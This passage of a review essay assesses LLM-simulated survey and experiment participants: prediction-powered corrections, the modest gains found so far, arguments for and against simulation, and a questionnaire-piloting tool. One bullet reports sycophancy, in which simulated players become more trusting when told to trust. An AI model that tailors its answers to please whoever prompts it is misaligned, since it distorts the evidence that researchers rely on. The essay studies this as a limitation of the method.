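Here σ²_d is the variance of the paired differences and σ²_f is the variance of the simulated answers. The second term is negligible (0.236 / 10,000), so a million more simulated participants would barely reduce the standard error. For 200 people alone, the standard error is √(0.25 / 200), or 0.035.

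| | Variance of paired differences | Pairs that disagree | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, no simulation | | | 0.035 |
| Corrected, close simulation | 0.15 | 16% | 0.028 |
| Corrected, poor simulation | 0.40 | 41% | 0.045 |

In the last row, using the 10,000 simulated answers makes the estimate worse than discarding them. That row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between people and their simulated counterparts, and the middle row to about 0.69. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.197 with the people they were modeled on. A model that shows the "correct answer" effect makes the estimate neither better nor worse, because if every simulated participant says yes, the formula gives 1 + (0.50 − 1) = 0.50, which is the human average, with the human standard error.

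Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, remove the risk of doing worse, at least in large samples, by adding a weight λ:

θ = human mean + λ × (mean of all simulated answers − mean of the paired simulated answers)

A λ of 0 ignores the simulation and a λ of 1 gives the full correction. The researcher calculates the best value from the data. When simulated participants far outnumber people and have a correlation of ρ with them, n people plus the simulation are worth about

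n / (1 − ρ²)

people. With the poor simulation, the best weight is about 0.18 and the 200 people become worth 207. With the close one they become worth roughly 380. Doubling the value of a human sample takes a correlation of about 0.71.

The method requires the simulated participants' backgrounds to come from the same population as the real people's, or the researcher must reweight them. The model must also be independent of the paired answers, so the researcher cannot adjust the prompt to fit those 200 people and then use them for the correction. This is a weaker requirement than the ban on training-data contamination, because the model's training data can include text about the topic or the experiment.

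So far, combining simulated answers with human ones has produced small gains. Hullman, Broska and colleagues report an earlier study in which Broska combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. This made the human data as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys. If a human decision costs a dollar, Broska's gain is worth at most $1,275. At a thousand tokens each, the simulated decisions would have cost $2,000 with text-davinci-003 and $200 with gpt-3.5-turbo. Better models would help only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

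Zhu and colleagues tested the correction on the foreign-policy experiments. They treated the full human results as the truth and ran the correction as if they had only part of them. With a quarter of the human answers, the correction halved the typical error of the raw simulation, from 0.224 to 0.112. But only the weighted correction did better than those human answers alone, and only barely. The average error was 0.086 for the human answers alone, 0.085 for the weighted correction and 0.100 for the full one. The best weight was only about 0.11.

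They then drew human samples that over-represented certain kinds of people, as samples of students or online volunteers do. In theory, simulating the missing groups could correct this. The full correction moved the estimate in the right direction in 53.9% of 120,000 draws and reduced the error in 40.7%. On average, it increased the error at every sample size they tried.

### The case for simulation and the case against it in principle

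The low gains describe current practice, and Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that current practice uses only a fraction of the available techniques. They name five obstacles, all of which they consider tractable:

- Diversity: simulated answers vary too little.
- Bias: they are inaccurate about particular groups.
- Sycophancy: the model tries to please, so simulated players in a trust game become more trusting when told to trust.
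- Alienness: answers look human in total, but the mechanism behind them isn't, and the match breaks down item by item.
- Generalization: accuracy drops outside familiar studies.

Proposed remedies include adding interviews and other detailed personal material to the prompt, training models further on behavioural data, and asking the model to forecast results as an expert instead of playing a participant. The REFLEX results support forecasting, because models predicted effects much better than they produced them. But a forecast of an average is a single opinion, and it gives the researcher no individual answers to analyse.

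The best evidence Anthis and colleagues cite is a set of 70 survey experiments from Hewitt's team. On a correlation adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 scored 0.82 and ordinary people asked to predict the results scored 0.84, so GPT-3.5 predicted about as well as the public. Anthis and colleagues note that Hewitt's team did not report how the models did on the results that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a scientist most needs help with. Of the 53 studies in their review, only the Hewitt study compared a model's predictions with human predictions of the same new data.

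Opponents argue that better techniques can't settle whether simulated answers can replace human ones. Schröder and colleagues summarise a mathematical proof by Iris van Rooij's team that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Any language model must therefore fail on some inputs. The proof doesn't identify those inputs, and a researcher needs a model to match people only on one kind of study, so the proof supports caution but doesn't rule out any particular use.

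Schröder and colleagues hold that models generalise to similar text and not to similar meanings. If so, models should fail in new situations, which are the reason for running a study. Models' success in simulating unpublished survey experiments counts against the strong form of this claim, unless those experiments closely resemble the training text. If they do, the argument doesn't rule out simulating a good deal of ordinary survey research. Neither side has offered a measure of similarity that could tell a researcher beforehand whether a new study is similar enough to simulate.

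Jacqueline Harding's team raises a more practical objection. Even a nearly perfect simulation leaves some doubt that only human data can remove, and a researcher who has those data could simply use them. Prediction-powered inference partly answers this objection, because it uses the human answers both to check the simulation and to calculate the estimate. But with a gain of 13%, many researchers would reasonably decide that the extra machinery isn't worth it. Hullman and colleagues concede this, and see the best prospects in expensive, high-stakes work such as health trials, where small gains in precision matter.

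### What an error costs

How accurate a simulation has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | What the simulation has to get right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting instructions | Ways in which people might misread a question | Someone reads a needless comment |
| Generating hypotheses | Which candidate effects are the larger ones | A human study follows a false lead, or nobody tests a good idea |
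| Estimating effects | Size, with a known margin of error | The planned study is too small, or the estimate misleads |
| Replacing a sample | Everything the conclusion depends on | A false finding stands, with no human data to contradict it |

Simulated answers have to meet the lowest standard when they are used to pilot a questionnaire. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that runs a draft questionnaire on 50 simulated participants. The tool looks for conflicting readings of a question in the reasoning the model writes before each answer, regardless of whether the answers are realistic. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past month. One simulated participant answered "not sure" because he didn't know how to recognise such content, and another answered "often" because she was good at spotting it. The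 question had mixed up exposure to AI-made content with the ability to recognise it. This ambiguity is a fault in the question whether or not the simulated participants resemble real people.

Four of the researchers rated the resulting criticisms of one survey, which a fifth researcher had written, from 0 to 3. The tool's criticisms averaged 2.44, while comments from a $200 pilot with six paid participants averaged 1.53. But Claude Opus 4.6, asked to criticise the same survey without simulating anyone, scored 2.31, which was not significantly different from the tool's average. The tool found 49 worthwhile problems that Claude alone missed, and Claude alone found 11 that the tool missed. Some of the tool's advantage may have come from using a newer model, Opus 4.8, to write its criticisms.

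Twelve researchers then tried the tool on their own studies. One was surveying women in Ethiopia about digital finance, and the tool flagged that her questions about borrowing a husband's phone made no sense for widows and unmarried women. False alarms were common but did little harm. The researchers lowered the severity of 199 criticisms and raised it for 51. Of the 11 who compared using the tool with reviewing a study alone, five had spent more time with the tool and four less. Simulated participants give weaker evidence that a question is clear than that it is flawed, since real people misread things that a model doesn't, as in the web-page tests.

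Generating hypotheses is riskier because most new ideas are wrong, and a significant simulated effect does little to identify the right ones. In tests by Cui's team, GPT-4 produced significant results almost as often for effects that had not been significant in people as for effects that had. Hullman and colleagues report better results for direction. In one set of simulated social situations, the model got the sign right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it missed were among the smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues, whose simulated groups matched the human direction in five of six comparisons, recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people. Random guessing would match at least five of six about 11% of the time, so their evidence for groups is weak.

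Researchers who use simulated answers to choose which studies to run will discover a false lead when they test it on people, but they won't notice when the simulation rejects a good idea, because nobody runs that study. Testing a few rejected ideas on people would show how often this happens. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories should routinely publish what the simulation favoured alongside the final human result.

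Anthis and colleagues also list estimating effect sizes for a later study among the uses that are ready now. The inflated effects in the large benchmarks make this a poor idea without a correction. Suppose the simulation gives d = 0.4, but the true effect is 0.28 because the model exaggerates by the factor of 1.43 that Cui's team found. A researcher planning for 0.4 would recruit about 200 people, but detecting 0.28 with the usual 80% probability takes about 400. With 200, the chance of detecting it is about 50%. When the effect size matters, simulated data therefore can't be used without the paired human sample.

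Replacing a human sample entirely requires meeting both of the Ludwig team's conditions, and checking the second requires the human participants the researcher hoped to replace. Anthis and colleagues accept that running complete studies without people is the hardest application, especially where a human study is impossible, as with a national policy or a new obedience experiment. They suggest testing parts of such a simulation in smaller human studies. This is worth doing, but the whole simulation can still be wrong even if each part is correct, as the two-player example from REFLEX showed.
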